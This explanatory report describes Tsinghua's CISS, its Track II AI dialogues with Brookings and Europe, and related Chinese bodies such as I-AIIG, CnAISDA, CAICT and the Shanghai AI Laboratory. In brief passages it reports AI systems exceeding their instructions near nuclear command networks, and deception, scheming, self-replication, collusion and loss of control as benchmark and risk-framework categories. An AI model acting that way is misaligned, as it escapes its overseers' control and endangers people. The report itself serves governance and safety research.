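# Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Other Chinese AI Governance Institutions

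## What is CISS and what does it do on AI?

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its researchers study China's foreign relations and security, and its programmes include work on artificial intelligence, the AUKUS defence pact and the waters of the Mekong. People who work on AI mostly know CISS for its unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, about how AI could affect war, crises and nuclear weapons. The talks began in October 2019 and are continuing.

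CISS has a background in diplomacy, and its AI work is mostly meeting foreign experts, comparing views with them and publishing what its own people conclude. Some of the many other Chinese institutions involved in AI governance build models or test them for dangerous abilities.

### Leadership and ties to the state

Tsinghua established the center on 7 November 2018, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), a booklet on its talks with European experts. Its founding chair is Fu Ying, a retired diplomat. The biographical note to Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* lists posts as vice foreign minister, ambassador to the United Kingdom, Australia and the Philippines, and chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Fu still travels for the center and led a Chinese delegation to an Arctic conference in Reykjavík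 in October 2026.

Da Wei, the current director, specialises in American foreign policy. According to his Delphi Forum speaker profile, *Da Wei*, he worked for more than twenty years at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, and ran its American institute from 2013 to 2017. Xiao Qian, one of three deputy directors, runs the AI work. She is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and directs the university's Office of International Affairs.

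CISS has closer ties to government than American think tanks typically do. Tsinghua is a public university with a Communist Party committee, and the CISS staff list names that committee's deputy secretary, Xiang Botao, as director of the center's management committee. In its mission statement, CISS says it serves China's foreign policy and national security. It also lists the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Finance among the bodies that commission projects from it. The list appears in a description of the AI project, so some of the commissions probably concern AI, but CISS gives no titles, dates or sums. Da Wei has written hundreds of policy papers for the Chinese government, according to the Bush China Foundation's *Da Wei*.

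So the center can send advice to officials, who can also request it. It is harder to know how far officials shape what CISS researchers tell foreigners. CISS (2026) reported that Xiao spoke at United Nations consultations on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, using official documents and positions to explain China's understanding of key concepts. During the same visit, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, briefed the delegation on Beijing's positions and encouraged it to keep taking part in such debates. CISS reports this coordination openly, but it doesn't show that the ministry dictates what the center's researchers say.

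### What a Track II dialogue is

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II refers to unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries, who can't commit their governments to anything. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly defines Track II as informal, non-governmental contact between private citizens or groups.

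In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, two American participants in the dialogue with CISS who have both worked in government, discussed why a government would care what outside experts agree on. Edelman said that serving officials seldom have a hundred hours to talk through one problem, or the time to write fifty pages on it, while outsiders do. He added that experts can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, and a government that dislikes what they find can walk away without having conceded anything.

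The same facts also limit what Track II talks can achieve. Edelman conceded that a Track II can never claim better access than a Track I, and could only hope that it offered better ideas. Hass described seven years of uneven progress, in which some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others brought sudden advances. IAPS warns that talks about advanced AI might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal capabilities that one side meant to keep secret.

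Some of the unofficial participants on both sides are quite close to power. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, leads the American delegation. Participants like Kahl and Fu presumably have a good idea of what their governments would accept, which is a large part of why they are useful.

### The dialogue with Brookings

Brookings and CISS host the same series of meetings under slightly different names, with Brookings calling the subject AI and *national* security and CISS calling it AI and *international* security. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two funders, the Berggruen Institute (an American think tank) and the Minderoo Foundation (an Australian philanthropy). It lists no US or Chinese ministry. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, also gave welcoming remarks at the public webinar recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence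 Impact Security Relations* (2025), and the foundation invited the CISS team to a New York roundtable on military AI, as CISS (2025) reported.

The teams normally meet in neutral countries, but during the pandemic they also met by video. Fu Ying and John Allen, then president of Brookings, opened the fifth round by video in October 2021, and CISS counted more than twenty members of the two teams taking part. Later rounds have been larger, with more than forty people at the fourteenth.

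The two teams began with military AI. Brookings reported that by the spring of 2024 they shared the view that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm proportionate, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also shared the view that a human being, not an AI system, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams found that they often meant different things by the same words, and started a glossary.

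Most of this is modest, since the laws of war already bind both countries. The nuclear point matters more, because Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in November 2024. There is no public evidence that the leaders took the idea from the dialogue, and the United States had already promised to keep humans in nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

It is also unclear whether the Brookings–CISS meetings contributed to the first official talks on AI between the two governments, held in Geneva in May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the meetings with helping to prepare for those talks. That is plausible, and preparing for official talks was one of the dialogue's stated aims. If the meetings did help, they didn't help much. In the podcast Brookings published, Hass called the official meeting "shambolic"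 because the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

From 2024 the unofficial agenda moved beyond the battlefield, toward what AI researchers call frontier risks, meaning severe dangers from the most advanced systems:

- At the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, the teams discussed terms, scenarios and cooperation on governance, according to CISS (2024).
- The eleventh, in Venice that October, opened with a session on the risks of advanced AI, as CISS (2024) reported.
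- In February 2025 the twelfth round, in Munich, took up the vocabulary of AI risk. The teams proposed twenty terms, and each side then defined nine of them.
- The thirteenth, in Dubai in November 2025, was mainly about risk tiers, according to CISS (2025). A risk-tiering framework sorts dangers into grades, so that the graver ones get stricter measures. The participants also ran scenario exercises, one on the threat from non-state actors and another on AI systems that behave inconsistently.
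- The fourteenth round met in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. CISS (2026) lists the meaning of "loss of control", risk tiers again, and misuse of AI by non-state actors, along with nuclear and biological security and ways of aligning AI systems so that people keep control of them.

The phrase "loss of control" shows why the teams spend so much time on terminology. It is common in English-language writing about AI safety, where it usually means that an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop. In a January 2026 paper, CISS noted that Chinese literature has no established definition and that writers generally treat the phrase as the opposite of control. That still leaves "control" undefined, so two governments could sign a promise to prevent loss of control and have different events in mind.

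The fourteenth is the most recent numbered round. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, still gave the total as fourteen in June 2026. The teams have since held what CISS calls an intersessional meeting, a smaller session between rounds, in Geneva on 17 June. In late September, members of the CISS project travelled to New York for the UN General Assembly's high-level week and, according to CISS, took part in "Tsinghua-Brookings Track II dialogues" there. CISS did not number these dialogues, so it is unclear whether they count as a fifteenth round.

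### The proposals of September 2026

In September 2026 the press reported that American and Chinese security experts wanted nuclear-style safeguards for AI. The proposals came out of the Brookings dialogue, but less directly than the headlines suggest, because the two delegations did not negotiate the text. The original publication, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, presents an American perspective and a Chinese one. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) names Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai as the authors. Both took part in the dialogue, and Jiang had also travelled to Geneva with the CISS delegation that June.

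Sisson and Jiang worry about much the same case. One country's AI system malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control, and interferes with the other country's nuclear command network. The other country then has minutes to decide whether it is under attack. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that neither country can use the phrase as cover for more automation, and he proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

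The hotline is the easiest of these to doubt, because a new line wouldn't make Chinese officials more willing to answer quickly in a crisis. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who pointed out that they refused American calls on the existing military line during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Freeman explained that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk before the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

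As of mid-September, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up an official China–US AI Dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel resembles Jiang's hotline, but this is weak evidence of influence because the proposals had been out for only about two weeks and the leaders had agreed in May to start official talks.

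### Europe, the United Nations and the Red Cross

CISS runs a second Track II series with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict-mediation organisation in Geneva. They held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. CISS describes two scenarios that the participants worked through. In the first, a military decision-support system, software that recommends actions to commanders, mistakes a civilian ship for a threat, and the countries involved have no agreed way to resolve the error. In the second, AI-enabled weapons are used in a land war, and the participants considered whether the designers, the operators or the people meant to supervise the decision are responsible for unintended harm.

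The experts' recommendations were cautious. They proposed phasing in confidence-building measures, which make each side's behaviour easier to interpret, starting with those that address technical faults such as bias and unreliability. They also recommended slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave time for human judgment. Probably their most practical suggestion was to invite observers from defence and foreign-policy institutions, which would bring the talks closer to people who could act on them.

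A fifth meeting followed in Munich on 10 February 2026. According to CISS (2026), its topic was the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors, including the different risks of open-source and closed models. Much the same topic was on the agenda for the fourteenth round with Brookings the next day.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) reported that it signed a partnership agreement with Tsinghua in the summer of 2026, formalizing its long-standing work with CISS. Xiao Qian already belonged to UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which brings together experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council, and UNIDIR had hosted a CISS doctoral researcher, Zheng Lefeng, as a fellow. In December 2025, CISS and the International Committee of the Red Cross held a symposium in Beijing on the responsible use of technology in humanitarian work. CISS has since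 taken up biology as well, holding a seminar on AI and biosecurity in October 2026 and receiving a delegation from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, in November to discuss the overlap between AI and biotechnology.

### Other Chinese institutions in the field

Four more institutions matter for understanding where CISS fits. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), also part of Tsinghua University and led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, studies how countries can govern AI together. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, works on policy research, technical standards and testing. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds AI models and tests their safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise founded by Brian Tse, researches AI safety and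 governance and connects Chinese experts with foreign ones.

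## How are CISS and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua connected?

CISS and I-AIIG, the institute that Xue Lan leads, are separate bodies at the same university, connected mainly by people. Xiao Qian, who runs the AI work at CISS, helped set up both and has a senior post in each. Their leaders also attend each other's events. There is much less evidence of joint research, and the public record shows no formal agreement or shared budget. I-AIIG lists three foreign universities, two UN bodies and an engineering federation as partners, but not CISS. The omission may mean little, since the list seems to be about partners outside Tsinghua.

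### I-AIIG and its ties to the state

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020, about a year and a half after it founded CISS. Besides doing research, the institute is meant to raise Tsinghua's standing in global AI governance and provide "intellectual support" for China's part in it. Xue, its dean, helped lead Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018.

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs I-AIIG's academic committee. *Academic Committee* lists Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, among the other members. CISS has nobody comparable among its leaders.

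Xue also advises the government. Brookings lists him as a counselor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance. A 2026 University of Hong Kong biography lists both posts as current. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call Xue an important outside adviser to the State Council and explain that policy ideas often reach China's leaders through academics. Xue's government posts are personal appointments, though, and don't make I-AIIG a government body.

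Tsinghua University (2020) reported that officials from the science, foreign and industry ministries gave keynote speeches at the first annual forum of Xue Lan's institute, I-AIIG, in December 2020. The science and foreign ministries also commission work from CISS.

Xue is also a nonresident fellow at Brookings' China center, but the fellowship alone doesn't show that Xue or I-AIIG has any role in the CISS dialogue.

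### People with posts in both

I-AIIG lists Xiao as one of its two vice deans, and both I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian* and CISS's *XIAO Qian* also give her CISS title. She came to Tsinghua in January 2019, two months after CISS opened and fifteen months before the university approved I-AIIG.

Xiao still held both posts in 2026. On 18 July, as I-AIIG's vice dean, she moderated two sessions of the institute's forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). On 3 September, CISS listed both her titles when it republished her *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), an article on US–China cooperation on AI safety that she had written for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*.

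Xiao's diplomatic background seems closer to CISS's work than to I-AIIG's. She worked for the foreign ministry from 2003 to 2014, with postings in Russia and Britain, and joined the staff of the National People's Congress's Foreign Affairs Committee in 2015. Fu Ying used to chair that committee, so the two had probably worked together before Tsinghua. Xiao has since done practical work for both institutions. CISS credits her as a key organizer of the annual forum that I-AIIG hosts and a participant in the US–China dialogues.

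Chen Qi takes a little more checking. CISS has a deputy director of that name, and I-AIIG has a research fellow of that name whose profile doesn't mention the CISS post. But I-AIIG's *CHEN Qi* and CISS's *CHEN Qi* both describe a Tsinghua professor who directs the university's center on China–US relations and edits the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*. I-AIIG also links to a CISS page under the profile. They are the same person. (One line differs: CISS puts Chen on an expert group of the UN's "National Security Committee", where I-AIIG has the Commission on Human Security. The UN has no national security committee, so this is probably a slip in translation.)

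Neither profile is dated, so it is unclear when Chen's fellowship began or whether it continues. The fellowship is probably a looser tie than Xiao's, because I-AIIG uses nonresident researchers and its *Research Fellows* includes professors with other jobs at Tsinghua, such as Shen Weixing, who directs an institute on AI and law.

In December 2020, during I-AIIG's first year, Tsinghua University described Fu Ying, the founding chair of CISS, as the institute's honorary dean. I-AIIG's current leadership list has no honorary dean, which could mean that Fu gave up the title or just that the list covers working posts. One of her deputies also helped to build I-AIIG. These ties suggest that I-AIIG was partly a project of the people who had just built CISS, although Xue and Yao were prominent enough not to need CISS's help.

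Dong Ting may be a fourth person connected to both CISS and I-AIIG. Dong, a member of the CISS project team, wrote a chapter on disinformation in the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues. In July someone called Dong Ting reviewed a news item for I-AIIG's website. I-AIIG gives the name in Latin letters with no biography, so this could be a different person.

### Shared events

I-AIIG's main public event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. For the 2023 edition, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) listed fifteen supporting bodies, including CISS and I-AIIG. This is fairly weak evidence of collaboration, because seven of the fifteen belonged to Tsinghua, which may simply have signed up all its units with an interest in AI.

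HKUST's *Speakers* (2023) lists Chen Qi under CISS and Xiao Qian under I-AIIG. Xiao works for both and could also have been listed under CISS. An event programme that names only one of her employers can therefore hide a connection, and counting CISS's activities by searching for its name could miss some.

In October 2025 Xue Lan spoke at a CISS event. CISS (2025) reported that its Symposium on Artificial Intelligence, Security, and Governance, held in Beijing on the 11th, brought together more than thirty experts from nine countries. The United States was not among the nine. There were four themes:

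- the risks that AI poses to international peace and security
- ways to reduce those risks and build confidence between countries
- the use of AI in armed conflict
- responsible AI governance

Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the security and technology programme at UNIDIR, described the UN's work on the subject and warned about the unpredictability of autonomous systems. The CISS programme focused on war and peace, but Xue spoke about governance more generally. He discussed regulation that lags behind technology, weak oversight and geopolitical tension, and wanted innovation and governance to develop together. Xiao then moderated the panel, this time as deputy director of CISS. CISS named Xue's institute, I-AIIG, when introducing him but did not describe it as a co-host.

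CISS and I-AIIG formally co-hosted a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 about frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, organized it. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), more than seventy people came, including science officials from foreign embassies. Yao opened the meeting, and Xue gave a talk on assessing countries' AI capabilities. I-AIIG named no speaker from CISS, so it is hard to tell how much CISS contributed beyond its name.

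The two institutions also share some outside contacts. The Minderoo Foundation, which helps fund the dialogue between CISS and Brookings, was a partner in an I-AIIG event in Geneva in July 2026. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, was on a panel that Xiao moderated at I-AIIG's Shanghai forum later that month. Ambassador Shen Jian, who had briefed the CISS delegation in June, spoke at the Geneva event. These contacts don't prove coordination, but a foreign funder or Chinese diplomat who deals with one institution will quite likely meet the other, and may well meet Xiao at both.

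### Different specialities

I-AIIG mostly studies how governments and international organisations should manage AI in civilian life. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) compares today's language models with the engines of early cars. Cars changed society only once there were roads, driving licences, insurance and traffic laws, and AI will need equivalents, such as rules on who owns data and who pays when a system fails. The institute's researchers have also published on how citizens respond when AI answers their enquiries to government, and on why some governments adopt AI faster than others.

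At the Shanghai forum, Xue presented a draft index that rates the AI capacity of 92 countries and counts regulation as part of that capacity. His vice dean Liang Zheng introduced a series of studies on how China uses AI in schools, finance, public services and transport. More than 300 people attended, and UN agencies supported the event.

The UN takes up a good deal of the institute's time:

- In March 2026 Xue spoke at a consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum where governments and others discuss AI. As I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026) reports, he argued that managing risk and promoting development belong to the same agenda.
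- In April, United Nations University (2026), the UN's research and teaching arm, announced a hub on ethical AI at I-AIIG. Liang coordinates it with a researcher from the university's institute in Macau. They plan joint studies on risk monitoring, a dual master's degree and training for policymakers, with an emphasis on developing countries.
- The Global Dialogue itself opened in Geneva on 6 July. I-AIIG (2026) co-hosted an official side event that day with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and nearly 200 people came. Xue proposed "safe zones" where scientists could work together on AI safety despite political tension, and objected to excluding researchers because of their nationality.
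- In September, during the General Assembly in New York, I-AIIG featured another session on practical AI governance, hosted at a United Nations University center.

CISS also works with UN bodies, but its UN contacts are mostly in disarmament. It specialises in how AI affects relations between powerful states, especially in a crisis. In February 2026 Xiao attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, along with delegations from 85 governments. CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026) gives only her CISS title. Her China-US Focus author page, *Xiao Qian*, also gives only that title. It lists eight articles from February 2024 to May 2026, several of them about the Munich Security Conference, the war in Ukraine or American AI policy. Xiao seems to use the CISS title when writing about the great powers and the I-AIIG title when chairing a panel of UN officials.

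### Where the work overlaps

This contrast is fairly accurate for military AI. I-AIIG's accounts of its July 2026 events in Shanghai and Geneva describe discussions of driverless cars, standards and help for poorer countries, but do not mention weapons. The contrast is much less accurate for the dangers of advanced AI, which both institutions now discuss.

On 30 April 2026, Xue spoke on Capitol Hill in Washington at a public meeting on the risks AI poses to humanity's survival. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired it. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) includes a transcript of Xue's answers.

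Sanders first asked whether the world had come together to address the threat. Xue thought it had tried, but that the efforts were fragmented and not very effective. He explained that people can't see the risks clearly, that governance changes more slowly than the technology, and that geopolitics keeps the main AI countries apart.

Xue said China responds to the risks quickly and accepts that its rules will have gaps, which it can fix later. He said officials try to work with companies and avoid heavy punishment when milder measures are enough, except when there is a clear danger to the public. He conceded that the system still has weaknesses.

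In his last answer, Xue rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race, and suggested that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and protocols for emergencies. Xiao (2026), writing under her CISS title, makes a similar case in *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*, though for somewhat different reasons. Xue expected that new inventions could put other countries' companies in the lead, while Xiao argues that AI depends on supply chains, research and talent that no country controls alone. Many Chinese experts dislike the race metaphor, so the resemblance isn't evidence that either borrowed from the other.

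Besides the Washington meeting, I-AIIG collaborated on a 2025 workshop in Geneva about preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Roundtable*. On 8 July 2026, the institute held a closed-door roundtable in Geneva, where more than forty people discussed frontier AI (I-AIIG, 2026). Russell and others on the first panel considered whether current tests of AI models work and what would give companies a reason to develop AI responsibly.

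CISS has meanwhile moved towards the same questions from the security side, as in its January 2026 paper on "loss of control". Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that China and the United States share a duty not to contribute jointly to "systemic, or even existential, risk". In her more detailed *Foreign Policy* article, she follows the International AI Safety Report in sorting the dangers into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. She thinks misuse by non-state actors offers the best chance of early cooperation, and would start with cyberattacks and biological misuse. For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical working group to compare ways of testing models and reporting incidents.

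The systemic risks Xiao describes include harm to children, lost jobs and changes in education, which are closer to I-AIIG's usual subjects than to military security. She suggests that the two governments may find it easiest to show goodwill on these risks, because they are the least politically sensitive.

The two institutions still tend to approach these dangers differently. Speakers at I-AIIG's events usually propose better testing, common standards and wider participation, often through the UN. In the *Foreign Policy* article, Xiao worries mainly that one government will mistake another's technical failure for an attack and have little time to find out. She therefore wants each side to name emergency contacts for AI, which could later grow into a fuller system for communicating in a crisis. Xue's call in Washington for emergency protocols is similar, though he did not say what they would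 contain.

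## How is CISS linked to CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI?

Of the three, Concordia AI has the closest documented ties to CISS, with which it has co-hosted at least two workshops on AI crises. CISS's ties to CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are looser and run mainly through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that organized the closed-door meeting in Shanghai in July 2026. CAICT, the laboratory and Tsinghua University all helped to found CnAISDA, but the list of founders doesn't include CISS by name.

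### CnAISDA

CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up since late 2023 to study and reduce the risks of advanced AI. I-AIIG lists eight founders:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which, like CAICT, comes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
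- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

Concordia AI is not a founder.

The network debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan's institute, I-AIIG, hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, while CISS had no formal part in the launch. But it was Fu Ying of CISS who explained the network to foreigners. She described it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes at a side event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*.

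Singer and colleagues give the fullest account of CnAISDA in a study published in June 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language news reports and party documents. They call Fu the network's public champion but found no mention of her on its website, which did list a phone number and address at Tsinghua. Fu's advocacy makes her a strong personal link between CISS and CnAISDA, but it doesn't show that CISS itself had a role in the network.

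Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions of frontier AI. Unlike the British and American institutes, it showed no sign of testing models itself. It also seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. They say this is partly because several Chinese groups appeared to be competing during 2024 to become the national AI safety institute, and a network spared the government from choosing between them.

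The network has since become more visible in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it organized a three-hour session on development and safety, which the state broadcaster CGTN advertised as a public forum in *Live* (2025). According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, this was the conference's first main session explicitly devoted to AI safety. Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told the audience that several institutions had established CnAISDA with the government's support. Fu had already written this, but Huo was the first official to confirm it in public. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the commission might be the network's backer. Huo's appearance is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't prove it.

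Xue and Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, spoke at the 2025 session. Concordia AI's partial list of notable participants includes nobody from CISS.

Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for grading AI safety capabilities at the closed-door meeting that CISS co-hosted a year later. The presentation is a direct but weak link between CISS and the laboratory. Andrew Yao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should have.

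I-AIIG wrote afterwards that CnAISDA would continue to advance research on testing frontier AI, which is more than Singer and colleagues had seen it do in 2025. But the new tests Yao described came from a Tsinghua team, and it is unclear whether CnAISDA does any testing in its own name.

### A survey that left CISS out

Elmgren and Guest, two of the three people who wrote the Carnegie study, had looked at the same field before CnAISDA existed. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (October 2024), a survey for IAPS, they used public sources to identify government-linked Chinese institutions that did similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. They looked for technical research and testing, work on safety standards, and international cooperation.

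Their summary table lists five recommended contacts for foreign institutes. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have ticks for all three kinds of work. I-AIIG has a tick for cooperation, and TC260, a national standards committee, has one for standards.

CISS appears in the text but not in the table. Elmgren and Guest didn't count it as a counterpart in its own right because it doesn't focus primarily on AI, but they thought foreign institutes might still find it worth engaging, mainly because of its dialogue with Brookings. They also noted its "high degree of staff overlap" with I-AIIG and listed Fu as I-AIIG's honorary chair, so she seems to have kept an honorary post there until at least 2024.

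The survey is now two years old. At the time, CISS had only just begun to discuss frontier risks with the Americans. It has since published on loss of control and joined CnAISDA's 2026 event. The survey's reason for leaving CISS out still seems sound, because CISS remains a foreign-policy think tank with an AI programme.

### CAICT

CAICT has tested AI systems as an outside evaluator since 2018. It also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies and universities, which probably gives it a good deal of influence over Chinese developers. Elmgren and Guest think companies take part in CAICT's tests largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps persuade customers.

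The early tests mostly covered the content of models' answers. CAICT's Fangsheng platform checked answers for violence, gender bias and offences against "public order and morality". It also tested for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which might reflect a worry that people could lose control of AI.

In February 2026, CAICT released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, a standard set of tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the benchmark's new section on frontier safety, which covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The benchmark also has new sections on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and on the use of AI in industries such as energy, finance and transport.

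The published results cover much less than the benchmark does. In 2025, CAICT reported only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. The first results for 2026 were for agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT also removes the names of the systems it tests, so outsiders can't use the results to compare companies.

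CAICT's other main tool is a set of voluntary promises. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They promised to:

- set up safety teams
- test their models
- protect data
- secure their infrastructure
- be open about their models
- advance research on frontier safety

Singer and colleagues see these as a Chinese version of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They take this as evidence that foreign ideas about safety can gain acceptance in China without a treaty. The Seoul text is more demanding in one respect, because its signatories promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger specific safety measures.

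CAICT and the alliance revised the commitments in July 2025 and released the new version at the CnAISDA session in Shanghai. Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had joined by then, bringing the total to 22 companies. The sixth promise now covered preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, but the text didn't define the frontier risks. A new seventh promise committed companies to take part in international dialogue on AI safety. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any one company does.

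CAICT also takes part in setting national standards. In March 2026, TC260 created a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is its chair, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs. The other three vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state body that evaluates the security of information technology. CISS has no representative among the group's leaders.

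CISS and CAICT overlap most clearly on loss of control. CISS wants Chinese and American experts to agree on what the phrase means, while CAICT has had to choose a definition it can test. Concordia AI's account of CAICT's benchmark doesn't mention CISS or indicate that CAICT took its terms from CISS's dialogue with Brookings.

The best-documented connection between CISS and CAICT is CnAISDA. CAICT and Tsinghua University, which CISS is part of, are both founding members. Shared membership gives their people occasions to meet, but it doesn't show that CISS and CAICT have worked together.

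CISS has also discussed safety testing without going through CAICT. In CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast episode named after a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, Xiao Qian talked with Chen Tianhao, who teaches public policy and law at Tsinghua, and Li Xiaojian, the founder of a start-up called Fangcun Leap, about trends in safety testing and the value of outside evaluators. One episode is weak evidence of whom CISS usually consults.

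### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support China's AI industry and make technical advances, but it has also published a good deal on safety. Its OpenCompass platform, which many developers use to compare models, includes some safety tests. SALAD-Bench, one of the lab's sets of tests, checks whether a model will help someone make biological or chemical weapons, launch a cyberattack or manipulate people, among other things.

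Zhou Bowen's slogan for this work is the "45-degree law", by which he means that developers should make AI safer at the same pace as they make it more capable. The name refers to a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, where a 45-degree line shows both increasing equally. He first presented the idea at the World AI Conference in 2024, along with yellow lines as warnings and red lines that AI systems must not cross.

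In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Concordia AI, which helped to write it, calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. It is a guide for developers, who are supposed to identify the risks of a model, set thresholds, test the model against them and then reduce the dangers they find. The red lines and early warning signs cover:

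- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that AI systems carry out without human control
- deception and scheming, where a model hides what it is trying to do
- self-replication, where a model copies itself
- collusion between AI systems

A companion technical report applied the framework to 18 leading models. This makes the framework more useful than a list of principles, because other researchers can dispute the thresholds and how the team tested for them. But the framework doesn't bind any developer, including the laboratory itself.

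CISS has worked on a similar problem in its talks with Brookings on risk tiers, which aim to help two governments agree on which dangers are serious enough to need joint attention. The laboratory grades a model by what it can do, so that its developer knows when to stop or add safeguards. Thresholds like these could help the governments agree, but it is unclear whether the CISS and Brookings delegations used the laboratory's.

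Several people from CISS and the laboratory have attended the same meetings. Zhou, then a chair professor at Tsinghua, spoke at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in December 2023. Chen Qi of CISS spoke in the same part of the programme, but on a different panel.

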